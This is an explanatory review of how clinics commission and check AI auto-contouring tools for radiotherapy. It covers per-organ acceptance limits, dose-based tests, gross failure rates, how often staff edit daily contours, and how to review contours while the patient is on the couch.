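Some apparent errors are only differences in definition. Fan and colleagues traced 19 of Radformation's 25 worst kidney contours to their own hospital, whose staff sometimes left out the renal pelvis, the part of the kidney where urine collects. At MD Anderson, the structure labelled "spinal cord" is the spinal canal, so a comparison with the software's cord contour made the new version look worse than it was. It helps to settle the definitions before calculating any scores.

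Two other precautions take little effort. The experts should draw the reference contour before they see the tool's, because a plausible outline on the screen influences where they draw their own. Rusanov and colleagues also advise against testing on public datasets, since the manufacturer may have trained the tool on the same scans.

### Limits for each organ

Overlap alone is a poor basis for a limit, because a contour with a piece missing can have a higher Dice score than one that is slightly too small all round. Rusanov and colleagues prefer surface Dice, the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other, and added path length, the length of outline someone would have to redraw. Both track correction time better than ordinary Dice. The software that calculates these scores also needs checking, because results from in-house versions have differed by up to 200%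 between institutions.

A clinic needs different limits for different organs. An abstract on 33 months of clinical use (ESTRO, 2026) reports requiring a surface Dice above 0.9 for critical organs and above 0.8 for others, at a tolerance of 2 mm. Fewer than 2% of contours failed for most organs, but about 20% failed for the muscles that squeeze food down the throat. These muscles are thin relative to the voxel size, and the contour errors had almost no effect on their mean dose. A clinic could reasonably relax the limit for these muscles, but doing so would be risky for a rectum that touches the target.

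Disagreement between experts is a sensible starting point for a limit, but experts disagree more about organs that are harder to see, so the limit allows more error for those organs. Whether that much error is tolerable depends on how it affects the dose. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a paper on quality assurance for medical AI, recommends a manual that describes each test, its metrics and its acceptance criteria. Writing the criteria down before testing also makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

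### Testing the dose

The simplest dose test is to measure a finished plan's dose within both the reference contour and the tool's contour. Tozuka and colleagues did this for 34 pelvic patients. In most of the cases where the two contours led to different verdicts, the tool's contour made an acceptable plan look like a violation, which would waste time but not hurt anyone. In one patient, however, the tool's rectum contour hid a real violation by lowering the apparent dose to the hottest 2% of the rectum by 4.25 Gy.

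A small average difference can hide large individual ones. At MD Anderson, the mean dose difference was below 1 Gy at every body site, yet Barati and colleagues report maximum differences of 11 Gy in the head and neck and 13 Gy in the chest.

Checking a contouring error against a finished plan probably understates the danger, because the optimiser worked from the correct contour. Rusanov and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the clinic optimises a plan on the tool's unedited contours and then measures the dose to the corrected ones. This shows what would happen if the reviewer approved everything. Their other two tests compare the tool's error with the difference between two human contours, and the whole assisted workflow with the manual one. The test on unedited contours seems the most informative of the three for online treatment, where the reviewer has only minutes.

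### What "clinically acceptable" has meant

Clinicians' opinions are supposed to identify problems that numerical measures miss, but researchers rarely ask for them in the same way. In a systematic review published by ESTRO (2026), Katherine Mackay and colleagues found 132 papers in which clinicians rated contours, using 126 different scales. Twenty-nine papers used a single rater. Only 15 formally checked whether the raters agreed, and 73 did not mention hiding the source of the contours from the raters.

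The scales differ on whether to accept a contour that needs a small correction, which is the most common case, so the same contour could pass in one study and fail in another. On the scale that Tozuka and colleagues used, a score of 3 out of 5 means both "acceptable" and "requires revisions for clinical use", and a contour failed only if at least two of the four reviewers scored it below 3. *Comparison between artificial intelligence-based and manual organ delineations* describes a four-grade scale, built by a panel of eight specialists, on which a contour needing minor changes is not accepted.

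The choice of cut-off score can also change how well a tool appears to perform. *Auto-segmentation of organs-of-interest clinical acceptability & reproducibility framework* (Marsilla, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto in which four experts scored contours of 19 head and neck structures without knowing who or what had drawn them. For the AI contours, 16 structures averaged at least 3 out of 5, the score for "minor edits needed", but only nine reached the stricter cut-off of 3.5.

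The same experts also scored human contours from routine treatment. Human contours averaged 3.8 and AI contours 3.4, and 78% of the human contours passed the cut-off, compared with 52% of the AI ones. The AI did worse in this test, but about a fifth of the human contours also failed. Without the human scores, a reader could not tell whether the AI's 52% pass rate reflected a weak tool or strict experts.

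Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, call clinical acceptability an "ill-defined concept" and recommend the five-point scale used at MD Anderson, as do Rusanov and colleagues. If more clinics adopted the scale, they could compare results. But like the ratings in the Ethos summary, it would mostly measure how much editing the contours need rather than how dangerous their errors are.

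### Gross failures in 500 patients

Few studies are large enough to measure how often a tool fails badly. One, from the Clatterbridge Cancer Centre in Liverpool, is *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024), which tested Mirada's DLC Expert on head and neck scans. Temple and Rowbottom used 50 patients with quality-checked contours to establish the tool's normal Dice score for the brainstem, the mandible and the two parotid (salivary) glands. They then ran the tool on 500 more patients and counted a gross failure wherever the score fell more than three standard deviations below normal.

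The test flagged 44 of 2,000 contours. An expert reviewed each one and found the human contour at fault in 20, leaving 24 true failures (1.2%). The failure rate ranged from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the mandible. Unusual anatomy explained 15 failures, including one in which the mandible contour included a surgical plate. Dental artefacts explained four, the patient's position explained three, and two had no visible cause.

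Temple and Rowbottom conclude that inspecting every contour may become unnecessary in the near future, provided that good enough automated checks replace it. They have a point that human inspectors may well overlook an error they almost never see. Since 22 of the 24 failures occurred in scans with something visibly unusual, a clinic might inspect every contour for patients with such scans and only sample the rest.

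But they found the causes after finding the failures. They don't report how many patients with plates or fillings had good contours, so the study doesn't show how many patients such a rule would send for inspection. The failure limits were also lenient. A right parotid contour passed with a Dice coefficient of 0.51, and a smaller error in a dangerous place would not have counted as a failure. One failed parotid contour stopped at the level of the dental artefacts, and a distance measure did not detect this because it used only slices that contained both contours.

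The failure rate per contour also understates the rate per patient. For four organs alone, the 24 failures affected between 11 and 24 of the 500 patients (2.2% to 4.8%). The model can draw 22 structures, and if each failed independently at 1.2%, 23% of patients would have at least one gross failure (1 − 0.988²² = 0.23). Failures probably cluster in the same difficult patients, so the real figure should be lower, but it could easily be several times 1.2%.

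Sampling might be defensible one day for an organ far from the target. The study does not support it for target contours, which it did not include, or for the organs that guide the target contour in an online session. The Royal College of Radiologists still wants a person to check every structure on every slice, and regards clinician review as the only method that can detect one-off failures.

### What a clean test proves

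If a tool fails in a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* randomly chosen patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Patients tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1.2% |
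|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 6% |
| 20 | 14% | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 97% |

A clinic that follows the college's minimum and finds nothing wrong in 20 patients can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight. It will probably see no failures if the tool is as reliable as the one in Liverpool, or even if it is somewhat worse. The MD Anderson team found a failure in one of 18 chest patients, where RayStation drew the spinal canal along the chest wall, but they could easily have seen none in a sample that size.

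Testing 300 patients against a three-expert consensus would take 900 expert contours per organ, which few departments could manage. One person can find gross failures without that reference, such as a spinal canal contour on the chest wall, by looking through 300 contours from a period in shadow mode. Temple and Rowbottom suggest counting major corrections over the first 500 uses for each new organ, which takes even less work but depends on staff noticing the errors during treatment planning.

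Even a large random sample may include few patients with rare anatomy. Suppose 5% of a clinic's prostate patients have an artificial hip. A random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. A sample of 300 would include about 15, and if the tool failed on none of those, a failure rate as high as 18% among such patients would still be plausible. Choosing these patients deliberately is more efficient, but the clinic has to report their results separately, because a sample full of difficult cases gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate.

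### Daily images and exclusions

Results from planning scans don't carry over to the images taken on the treatment machine. The college states that a tool for online adaptation needs training on those images, and its commissioning recommendations also apply to online adaptation. A clinic therefore needs a second test set made up of treatment-machine images, especially for a product like Ethos, whose manufacturer did not report separate results for cone-beam images.

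Repeated daily images of the same patients make a test look larger than it is. Thirty patients with ten sessions each provide 300 images. If failures occur independently in each image, finding none would put the failure rate below about 1%. If failures cluster by patient, the 300 images count as little more than 30 cases, and up to about 10% of patients could still be affected.

At least part of the reference set should be contours that experts drew from scratch on the daily image. Many of the approved contours from earlier adaptive sessions began as the software's own output. If these are used as the reference, an error that staff accepted will count as correct.

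A clinic can exclude the patients, body sites and organs for which it can't test the tool well. The college's examples are artificial hips, previous surgery, pacemakers and scans with an extended field of view, and a clinic may add any group in which its own tests went badly. MD Anderson excluded one entire body site. It also left out 25 of the 70 organs that RayStation can draw, because it had no validated reference for them and did not use them clinically. The college also wants clinics to keep a fully manual route available. For online treatment, staff need to apply the exclusions when they book the patient, since drawing every organ by hand during a session could take longer than the patient can lie still.

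## Measuring errors and edits in daily contours

Commissioning uses scans that experts have already contoured. In an online session, the software contours an image taken minutes earlier, so staff have no reference contours to compare with its output. Most evidence on daily accuracy therefore comes from counting the edits that staff make. Some teams have also rerun sessions without the edits to estimate the dose the patient would have received. The results are broadly consistent. Staff can often leave the contours of healthy organs unedited, but leaving the target contour unedited reduces the target's dose coverage, sometimes severely in a few patients.

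### How often staff edit

In Berlin, Kalinauskaite and colleagues graded the corrections in 613 prostate fractions, from 34 patients treated with Ethos 1.1.

| Structure | No edit | Minor | Intermediate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 53% | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| Rectum | 45% | 48% | 6% | 1% |
| Seminal vesicles | 27% | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| Prostate | 18% | 56% | 21% | 5% |
| Bowel | 9% | 18% | 53% | 21% |

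The bowel, which changes position from day to day, had by far the worst contours. Byrne, Archibald‐Heeren and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* that its contour in version 1.0 was too inconsistent to use as an influencer.

The Berlin physicians corrected the target more or less often depending on how the software produced it. They corrected it in 61% of fractions when the bladder and rectum guided the target, in 51% when the prostate did too, and in 11% when the software built the target directly from the organ contours. All three variants used the same neural network. Much of the work had moved to the earlier influencer review, whose median time rose from 2.2 to 4.3 minutes between the first and last variants, while the median target review fell from 5.6 to 2.5 minutes. Total session time did not differ significantly.

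Cervical and endometrial cancers need more editing. An Amsterdam abstract that ESTRO published in 2026 covers 20 patients and 492 sessions on Ethos. Staff adjusted influencers in 91.9% of sessions and targets in 43.7%. In the later series of 744 sessions, every patient needed corrections to both influencers and targets. Barten and colleagues also cite a study of boosted lymph nodes, which get a higher dose than the rest of the target. In 3.7% of these nodes, the 95th-percentile distance between the software's contour and the corrected one was more than 30 mm.

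The highest rates of target editing come from the head and neck. *Impact of Manual Contour Editing on Plan Quality* (2024) covers 349 fractions from 44 patients treated on a cone-beam system. Even after correcting the influencers, physicians edited targets in 81% to 96% of fractions, depending on the target. They edited the remaining organs less often, from 2% of fractions for the brachial plexus (nerves to the arm) to 68% for the oral cavity.

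Earlier prostate contours seem to have needed less editing. Byrne and colleagues followed 18 patients over 366 fractions, about half of them simulated, on Ethos 1.0 and its first maintenance release. Influencers needed no edits in 11% of fractions and minor edits in 81%, while 72% of targets needed no edits. All major bladder edits were in one patient with an artificial hip. Among the organs that don't guide the target, the sigmoid colon needed edits most often.

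### Edit rates and error rates

Staff change some contours that were good enough and leave some wrong ones alone, so these percentages are not error rates. The invented figures below show two clinics where staff edit 30 of every 100 contours.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and edited | 8 | 25 |
| Wrong and left alone | 2 | 15 |
| Acceptable but edited | 22 | 5 |
| Acceptable and left alone | 68 | 55 |
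| **Total edited** | **30** | **30** |
| **Total wrong** | **10** | **40** |

Clinic A has a good tool and fussy reviewers. Clinic B has a poor tool, and its reviewers let 15 errors through. The edit rate *E* follows from

*E* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of contours that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong ones that reviewers edit, and *f* the share of acceptable ones that they edit anyway. A clinic that knows only *E* can't work out the other three. Even this is generous to the reviewers, because it treats every edited error as fixed. Physicians often correct an error only partly, as Guberina and colleagues found for bladder targets.

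Unnecessary edits are common, as with the Amsterdam corrections inside the PTV, but Barten and colleagues write that it remains unclear which edits a good plan requires. Another Amsterdam team, Weststrate and colleagues, treated ten patients with oesophageal cancer on Ethos 2.0 and report edits in 117 of 230 fractions (51%) in an abstract in ESTRO's 2026 collection. They could compare plans made with and without the edits for 74 of the edited fractions, and four of the plans without edits would have fallen below the clinic's thresholds for target coverage. If those 74 fractions are typical, only about 6 of the 230 (3%) needed editing to meet the coverage goals. This figure excludes errors that staff overlooked, because the corrected contour served as the reference.

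Reviewers also differ in what they will accept. In *BAT-RM* (2026), 13 clinicians reviewed the same contours from a cervical cancer model and left between 31% and 70% of cases unedited, depending on their experience. Those with less than ten years' experience changed an average of 1.7 slices per case, compared with 0.4 for the most experienced. In *Personalising Deformable Image Registration with Clinical Context and Deformation History* (2026), two radiation oncologists rated contours that software had carried from one planning scan to the next. They agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.58 for targets and 0.62 for organs. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

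Local rules add to the variation between studies. Byrne's team told staff to ignore target errors under 2 mm, which helps explain why so many targets went unedited. Studies also define "minor" edits differently. Byrne and colleagues used the term for small edits on fewer than 10% of slices. *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment* (Prunaretty, Mekki and colleagues, Montpellier, 2024) used it for corrections of up to 25% of a structure's volume, so restoring a missing quarter of a tumour bed would count as minor.

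To measure errors directly, someone has to contour the image without seeing the software's version. Åström, Sibolt and colleagues (2024) did this for bladder cancer near Copenhagen in *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy*. They took one cone-beam image from each of ten patients and had the bladder drawn blind. Seven radiotherapy technicians then separately reviewed and edited the AI contour of each image, which gave 70 edited contours.

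The AI contours were too small by a median of 15.5 cm³ in bladders of 49 to 212 cm³, while the edited ones were slightly too large, by 4.5 cm³. Editing raised the median Dice coefficient only from 0.84 to 0.87, but when the team made plans on the contours with the usual margins, the true bladder got enough dose in 6 of 10 plans without edits and in 68 of 70 with them. Ten images are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably (6 of 10 is compatible with enough dose in anywhere from 26% to 88% of plans), but the direction of the error was consistent. The technicians' volumes for the same bladder typically varied by about 8%. Their slight overdrawing probably improved coverage but also gave the tissue around the bladder some extra dose.

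Most studies that compare doses use edited software contours as the reference instead of blind ones, so they probably understate the harm of leaving contours unedited.

### Dose to organs at risk

Editing the contours of healthy organs seldom changes their dose much. In the breast study, Prunaretty and colleagues simulated five sessions for each of 20 patients on an Ethos 1.1 emulator, a copy of the software for use outside treatment. Two oncologists reviewed the contours and wanted no change or only minor changes to 98.6% of those for the heart, lung and breast. Editing changed the organ doses by less than 0.1 Gy, except for a 0.6 Gy change in the hottest 2 cm³ of the heart, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

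*Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports no difference in target coverage or organ dose between plans made on edited and unedited organ contours. For proton therapy of lung and head and neck cancers, Smolders (2023) likewise concludes that organ contours rarely need manual adjustment, but that target contours do need it.

Influencers are the exception, and the head and neck study separates them from the other organs. When physicians edited influencers and targets but left the remaining organs alone, more than 95.5% of plans met the patient's dose goals. When they edited only the influencers, target coverage was inadequate. A clinic could therefore save time by leaving the other organs unedited while still reviewing the influencers.

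Organ doses can also be low because the software drew the target too small. The plan then treats less tissue, so the neighbouring organs get less dose. A clinic that checked only the organ doses would mistake this for an improvement.

### Dose to the target

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical cancer*, reran 265 fractions from ten patients in Beijing on an Ethos emulator without any edits. Five patients still had a uterus (140 fractions) and five had undergone surgery (125 fractions). Physicians had judged that about 92% of targets needed no edits or only minor ones. Contours of the uterus were the least accurate, with a mean Dice of 0.76 and a 95th-percentile distance of 10 mm, and those of the upper vagina were also poor.

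The team then measured three kinds of plan against the physicians' corrected contours. The first four rows below give the average share of each PTV that received the full prescribed dose, where higher is better. The last row gives the share of the rectum that received at least 40 Gy, where lower is better.

| | Adapted, edited | Adapted, unedited | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterus | 98.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
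| Cervix and nearby tissue | 96.7% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Vagina, after surgery | 96.4% | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| Lymph nodes, after surgery | 96.8% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Rectum above 40 Gy, uterus present | 55.1% | 53.9% | 70.3% |

Without edits, the adapted plan covered these PTVs about as well as the original plan would have, and the cervix slightly worse. Most of the coverage gained by adapting was therefore lost, although the rectum was still much better spared. The margins were adequate on average, since at least 97% of each CTV received the full dose. Zhang and colleagues call the contours clinically acceptable, which seems fair for the average fraction. But coverage of the vaginal CTV varied far more without edits, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 0.04 with edits.

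A prostate study shows where such variation can come from. In *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy via ethos for prostate cancer patients*, Moazzezi, Rose and colleagues (2021) simulated ten fractions for each of 25 patients in San Diego. They used an emulator of an early Ethos release, MR1, and accepted every contour as drawn. A physicist and a physician later corrected the contours, making changes in 96% of fractions, but for 70% of targets the correction was less than 10% of the volume. The most common error was including too much of the seminal vesicles.

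In 24 of the patients, D98% for the corrected target exceeded 95% of the prescribed dose in 97% of fractions with adaptation and 89% without it. In the remaining patient, the top of the prostate bulged into the bladder, and the software left it out at all ten fractions, removing about 31% of the target. Adapting the plan gave this man worse coverage than not adapting it.

Moazzezi and colleagues excluded this patient from the 97% figure. If all ten of his fractions fell short, as seems likely, the failure rate would rise from 3% to about 7%. Nobody could have detected the errors in the other patients from the dose figures either, because D98%, measured on the software's own contours, was above 99% in every adapted plan in the analysis.

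Coverage met the goal for 97.9% of breast targets but only 68.8% of boost targets (the tumour bed, which receives extra dose). The oncologists rated 22.2% of the boost contours as unusable or in need of major correction. The software had carried these contours over from the planning scan by rigid registration, which moves a contour without changing its shape, so the neural network did not directly cause the errors. The tumour bed is also hard to see on cone-beam images.

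One bad fraction matters much less than an error repeated every day. Suppose part of a tumour gets only 70% of its daily dose whenever the contour misses it. One miss in 20 fractions still leaves that part with 98.5% of the planned total, and one miss in seven fractions leaves it with about 96%. If the miss happens every day, as it would have for the man in San Diego, that part receives only 70%. Averages across a group of patients hide this case, so results should also be added up for each patient.

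### A Dice threshold for leaving contours alone

David Tilly and colleagues at Uppsala tried to work out how accurate a contour must be before a clinic can skip editing. In an abstract in ESTRO's 2026 collection, they report on 24 prostate fractions on an MR-linac. Each course had seven fractions of 6.1 Gy, with a 3 mm margin. They made plans using a neural network's contours and evaluated those plans on an expert's contours. Every plan met the limits for the bladder and rectum. But the network's target contours tended to be too small, and plans met the coverage goal when the Dice coefficient for the PTV was at least 0.91. They propose this as the accuracy needed for automated planning.

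The cut-off is based on only 24 fractions, and the team found it in the same fractions in which it appeared to work. A truncated contour could also pass the threshold. A spherical PTV with a radius of 28 mm would still score 0.92 if it lost a cap 14 mm deep on one side.

Other results don't fit a general threshold either. The unedited head and neck targets had mean Dice coefficients of 0.86 to 0.92, but their plans were inadequate. In the breast study, the worst contour of the lymph nodes behind the breastbone scored 0.34 against one oncologist's version, yet the dose was fine, largely because those nodes had a 5 mm margin. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of a head and neck contouring competition that found no clear correlation between geometric accuracy and meeting the dose goals. The Uppsala threshold may still be useful for commissioning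 the same model with the same margin. Clinics can't apply it on the day of treatment, because calculating a Dice coefficient requires an expert contour for comparison, and they use the model to avoid drawing one.

A second MR-linac abstract in ESTRO's collection reports more favourable results for unedited contours. It covers 80 fractions from 20 patients with high-risk prostate cancer, planned with a 5 mm margin on contours made by combining deep learning with deformable registration. These plans covered the CTV better and broke the rectum and bladder limits less often than the plans the patients had received, which staff had only shifted to match the day's image.

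The two abstracts are compatible because the second uses a wider margin and compares unedited contours with no recontouring, whereas Uppsala compares them with expert contours. *Review of cone beam computed tomography based online adaptive radiotherapy* describes a lung cancer series of 10 patients and 290 fractions that showed both effects. Adapting on unedited contours improved target coverage, and manual edits improved it further. A clinic that now only shifts its plans could gain from using unedited contours, but one that already corrects the target every day would probably lose coverage by leaving them unedited.

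### Time saved, and which edits to skip

Automatic contours save time even when staff review them. Konrad, Brink and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and time gain of implementing artificial intelligence-based delineation tools*, measured this in 15 prostate patients treated on a 1.5 T MR-linac. Five patients had the standard contouring workflow for all 20 fractions. The other ten had it for the first three fractions, then switched to contours from a neural network trained in-house. Contouring time fell from 9.8 to 5.3 minutes, and target movement less often required a second adaptation.

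The largest prostate series covered 69 patients and 1,366 Ethos sessions. Malygina and colleagues cut the mean time for imaging and contour review from 16.0 to 10.5 minutes by automating one structure, the back wall of the rectum. Few clinics use that structure, so most can't expect the same gain. A better imager shortened this step by only another half minute, which may have been chance.

Physician review reduces the time saved by AI contouring. *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment* reports that, on prostate images from the HyperSight scanner, AI alone cut contouring time per slice by about 90%, and AI with a physician's validation cut it by about 60%. Validation therefore takes up roughly three-quarters of the time in the combined workflow.

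The time saved also varies by organ. Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, timed the initial planning of 22 lung cancer patients in Munich, half with automatic contours and half without. The median total was 12.5 minutes with automatic contours and 25 minutes without, and nearly all of the difference came from the lungs. Correcting the oesophagus and windpipe took slightly longer than drawing them by hand, though this could be due to chance. For most organs, geometric scores did not predict how long the corrections would take.

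Skipping minor edits would probably save little time. In Berlin, contouring took a median of 4 minutes when nobody corrected anything, and each further correction added about 0.7 minutes. Major corrections added 5.6 minutes and intermediate ones 2.2, while minor ones made no clear difference. Most of the delay therefore came from larger edits, which are the ones a clinic most needs to make.

Skipping every edit saves more time. In Beijing, the time from the first image to choosing a plan averaged about 8 minutes without edits. With edits, it averaged 14.5 minutes for patients after surgery and 18 for those with a uterus. Kalinauskaite and colleagues estimated that each extra minute between the first and second images multiplies the odds of a visible change inside the PTV by about 1.1, so seven extra minutes would roughly double the odds. For an edit that moves a contour by 1 mm, well inside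 the margin, the harm from delay may therefore outweigh the gain in accuracy.

The Montpellier team turned its results into rules for each structure. Oncologists there no longer correct the contours of the heart, lungs, breasts or the lymph nodes behind the breastbone. They may move the target but not reshape it. For the boost, the software now expands a region around the surgical clips, which show up clearly on cone-beam images, and the oncologist checks that it has outlined the clips correctly. The rules are based on 20 patients, none of whom had unusual anatomy such as a breast expander, so a clinic that adopted them would still need to look at every contour in such patients.

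## Reviewing contours while the patient waits

Careful correction takes only staff time in a planning office, but when the patient is on the treatment couch, it also gives their organs time to move. The reviewer has to find the errors that affect the dose and stop editing before movement makes the corrected contours inaccurate. Editing also removes less error than it appears to. In the best experiment on the subject, physicians who edited a wrong target contour left most of the error in place.

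### What to look at first

Staff start with the influencers, since one correction to the bladder can save several to the target. The benefit depends on the treatment site. For whole-breast treatment, *Clinical Implementation of Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Guided Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* compares 25 target contours made with the breast as an influencer and 25 made without it. The clinic dropped the influencer after finding that 14 of the contours made with it needed no edits, compared with 19 of those made without it.

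The reviewer checks the target next, and the day's image is often not enough to judge it. In bladder cancer, the CTV may cover only the part of the bladder wall around the tumour, and a cone-beam image doesn't show where that part ends. The reviewer needs to see the planning scan and its approved contours beside the day's image, and checks that the target is in the same place relative to fixed landmarks. In Amsterdam, patients with cervical cancer have three markers implanted at the top of the vagina so that staff can find the cervix.

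Ray, Harms and colleagues (2026) give similar advice for Ethos in *Best Practice*. They recommend a planning CT with 2 mm slices, like the daily image, so that a reviewer can count slices. If the approved target extends five slices from a landmark, the daily target should too. For the pancreas, they outline nearby blood vessels on the planning scan and copy those outlines to the daily image with the target, as an alignment guide. The advice draws on hundreds of cases at several American hospitals rather than on trials, and two of the five authors are paid consultants to Varian.

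Checking more than one view helps. Horizontal slices show errors at the sides of a contour, but a contour that stops too early at the top can look correct on every slice it covers. The gap is easier to see from the front or the side. If registration has badly distorted a target's contour, Ethos lets staff replace it with an unwarped copy of the planning contour and edit that.

Reviewers check organs near the high dose after the target. Several clinics edit organs only inside a zone around the PTV, but the size of the zone varies. On an MR-guided system, the oncologist in *Case report* edits organs within 2 cm of the PTV horizontally and 3 cm vertically. The Ethos zone in *External evaluation of a deep learning-based algorithm* extends 3 cm horizontally and 1.2 cm vertically, while *Adaptive-Driven CT Simulation-Free Soft Tissue Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy* uses 2 cm. A zone works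 well for limits on the hottest small part of an organ, which usually lies close to the target, but less well for mean dose or measures such as V40Gy, which depend on the whole contour.

The body outline needs checking too, although users can't edit it on Ethos. Ray and colleagues found that the software sometimes left out wet gauze, which some clinics lay on the skin to raise the surface dose. The dose calculation then ignores the gauze, even though the beam passes through it.

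Recurring errors are better handled before the first session. At Ray and colleagues' hospitals, the neural network drew kidneys poorly, so staff had the software carry over the planning contours by registration instead, which left much less to edit. For a patient whose bladder contour kept including a large cyst, they outlined the cyst separately and had the software subtract it. Over a long course, this can spare staff from making the same correction 20 to 30 times, which several people might each have done slightly differently.

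### When to stop, and what to do instead

Ray and colleagues advise staff to edit contours only where the change would affect the dose. Barten and colleagues used a similar rule for targets. Both rules take judgement, because the reviewer has to approve the contours before seeing the final dose. Reviewers can reasonably stop editing when the remaining errors are smaller than the movement expected in the time it would take to fix them.

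Deciding when to abandon the adapted plan is easier in advance. Ray and colleagues recommend writing down, before the first session, the criteria for treating with the adapted plan, using the scheduled plan or starting again. The Amsterdam protocol uses colours to set out what staff should do. Green means that the therapists continue, orange that they discuss the finding with an expert after treatment, and red that they stop and call an oncologist or physicist at once.

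When staff can't trust the day's contours, they can fall back on the scheduled plan, because its beams don't depend on those contours. A wrong contour may still mislead staff comparing the scheduled and adapted plans, but it can't shift the scheduled dose away from the tumour. However, if a clinic has cut its margins because it adapts every day, the scheduled plan may miss the target. Ray and colleagues describe a way to avoid this on Ethos by keeping the standard margins for the scheduled plan and using smaller ones only for the adapted plans.

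Sometimes the adapted plan fails to calculate. One cause is a speck of target accidentally drawn outside the treatment field, so the contours are the first thing to check. In other sessions the plan calculates but breaks a dose limit, and staff can't change the dose goals with the patient on the couch. Ray and colleagues mention that staff can work around this by drawing the organ slightly too large, or trimming the target next to it, so that the optimiser leaves more space between them. This may produce an acceptable plan, but the saved contours no longer match the anatomy. A clinic that later uses approved contours to measure the software's accuracy should leave these sessions out.

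The second image is the last chance to stop. Ethos does not let staff redraw contours on it, so if the organs have changed too much for a couch shift to correct, staff have to restart the session.

### Who reviews, and how they learn

Guberina and colleagues cite guidance from an AAPM task group that the treating oncologist should make the final check of an image registration. Few departments can keep an oncologist at the machine all day. *The Radiation Therapist profession through the lens of new technology*, which grew out of European workshops, calls constant attendance unsustainable and on-call support ineffective. The Amsterdam cervical cancer data are more favorable to on-call support. Median session time was 32.5 minutes for each patient's first five sessions, which were supervised, and 32.0 minutes for the later ones, which therapists led. These times do not measure the quality of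 the contours.

Clinics divide the work differently. In Berlin, therapists review the influencers and oncologists review the targets. *Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer* (Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues, 2024) reports that therapists in Amsterdam now run these treatments by themselves as standard practice. The MR-linac team in *Old dogs, new tricks* has oncologists on a rota, so they often contour each other's patients. They learn what to expect at a weekly half-hour meeting.

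An expert could also review contours remotely. *Feasibility of Conebeam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for neoadjuvant treatment*, which describes an early rectal cancer programme, reports that the team was looking into remote viewing of the console so that a physician or physicist would not have to be at the machine. Therapists in the programme took a contouring course and a workshop on local rules, then trained individually for 40 hours. An oncologist and a physicist supervised them for the first 12 patients.

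Other programmes require therapists to complete a set number of cases. For prostate treatment on an MR-linac, *Evaluation of daily online contour adaptation by radiation therapists* describes four to six weeks of training, with five practice contours and 15 online sessions alongside an oncologist. Certified therapists still work under supervision for each patient's first session. *Introduction of radiation therapist‐led adaptive treatments on a 1.5 T MR‐Linac* describes a programme that requires 20 practice plans and 10 supervised online ones. Trainees must also learn a decision tree for calling the oncologist. The Amsterdam therapists practised on an Ethos emulator and completed ten supervised sessions before they treated cervical cancer independently. More experienced therapists still check their work every week.

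Trained therapists seem to contour about as well as oncologists. In the pilot study *Feasibility of Therapist‐Driven MR‐Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease*, Moreira, Li and colleagues compared both groups' contours with a consensus drawn by oncologists and found equivalent accuracy, with no clinically significant change in dose. That supports letting therapists contour, but it doesn't show how well either group spots a software error. Certification has a similar weakness. An oncologist approves the trainee's finished contour, and if both have been looking at the same software outline, they may miss the same mistake. Planting errors in the outlines is a stricter test of whether reviewers catch them.

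### What moves during the edits

The bladder is the best-measured example of an organ changing while the patient waits. *Quantification and dosimetric impact of intra‐fractional bladder changes* (Valencia Lozano, Buss and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and second images from 183 Ethos sessions in ten patients at Columbia University. Adaptation took 19.7 minutes on average. Bladders filled for treatment grew by 3.4 cm³ a minute, and emptied bladders grew by 0.8 cm³ a minute.

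At the faster rate, the bladder gains 34 cm³ during a ten-minute contour review. If a spherical bladder of 150 cm³ grew evenly by that much, its surface would move outwards by 2.3 mm. Real bladders expand mostly upwards, so the top moves further. In the Columbia patients with full bladders, 16% of the bladder's volume shifted by more than 5 mm up or down during adaptation, compared with 5% in patients with empty bladders.

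When the full bladder was the target, the movement reduced the median share of the high-dose PTV that received at least 95% of the prescribed dose from 94.0% as planned to 86.6% on the later anatomy. CTV coverage fell much less, as the margin is meant to ensure, and coverage of empty bladders hardly changed. Time alone predicted movement poorly, accounting for 27% of the variation in volume change. A clinic therefore can't correct for filling by assuming a standard rate, and on Ethos, staff have no image between the first scan and the verification scan to show how a particular bladder is filling.

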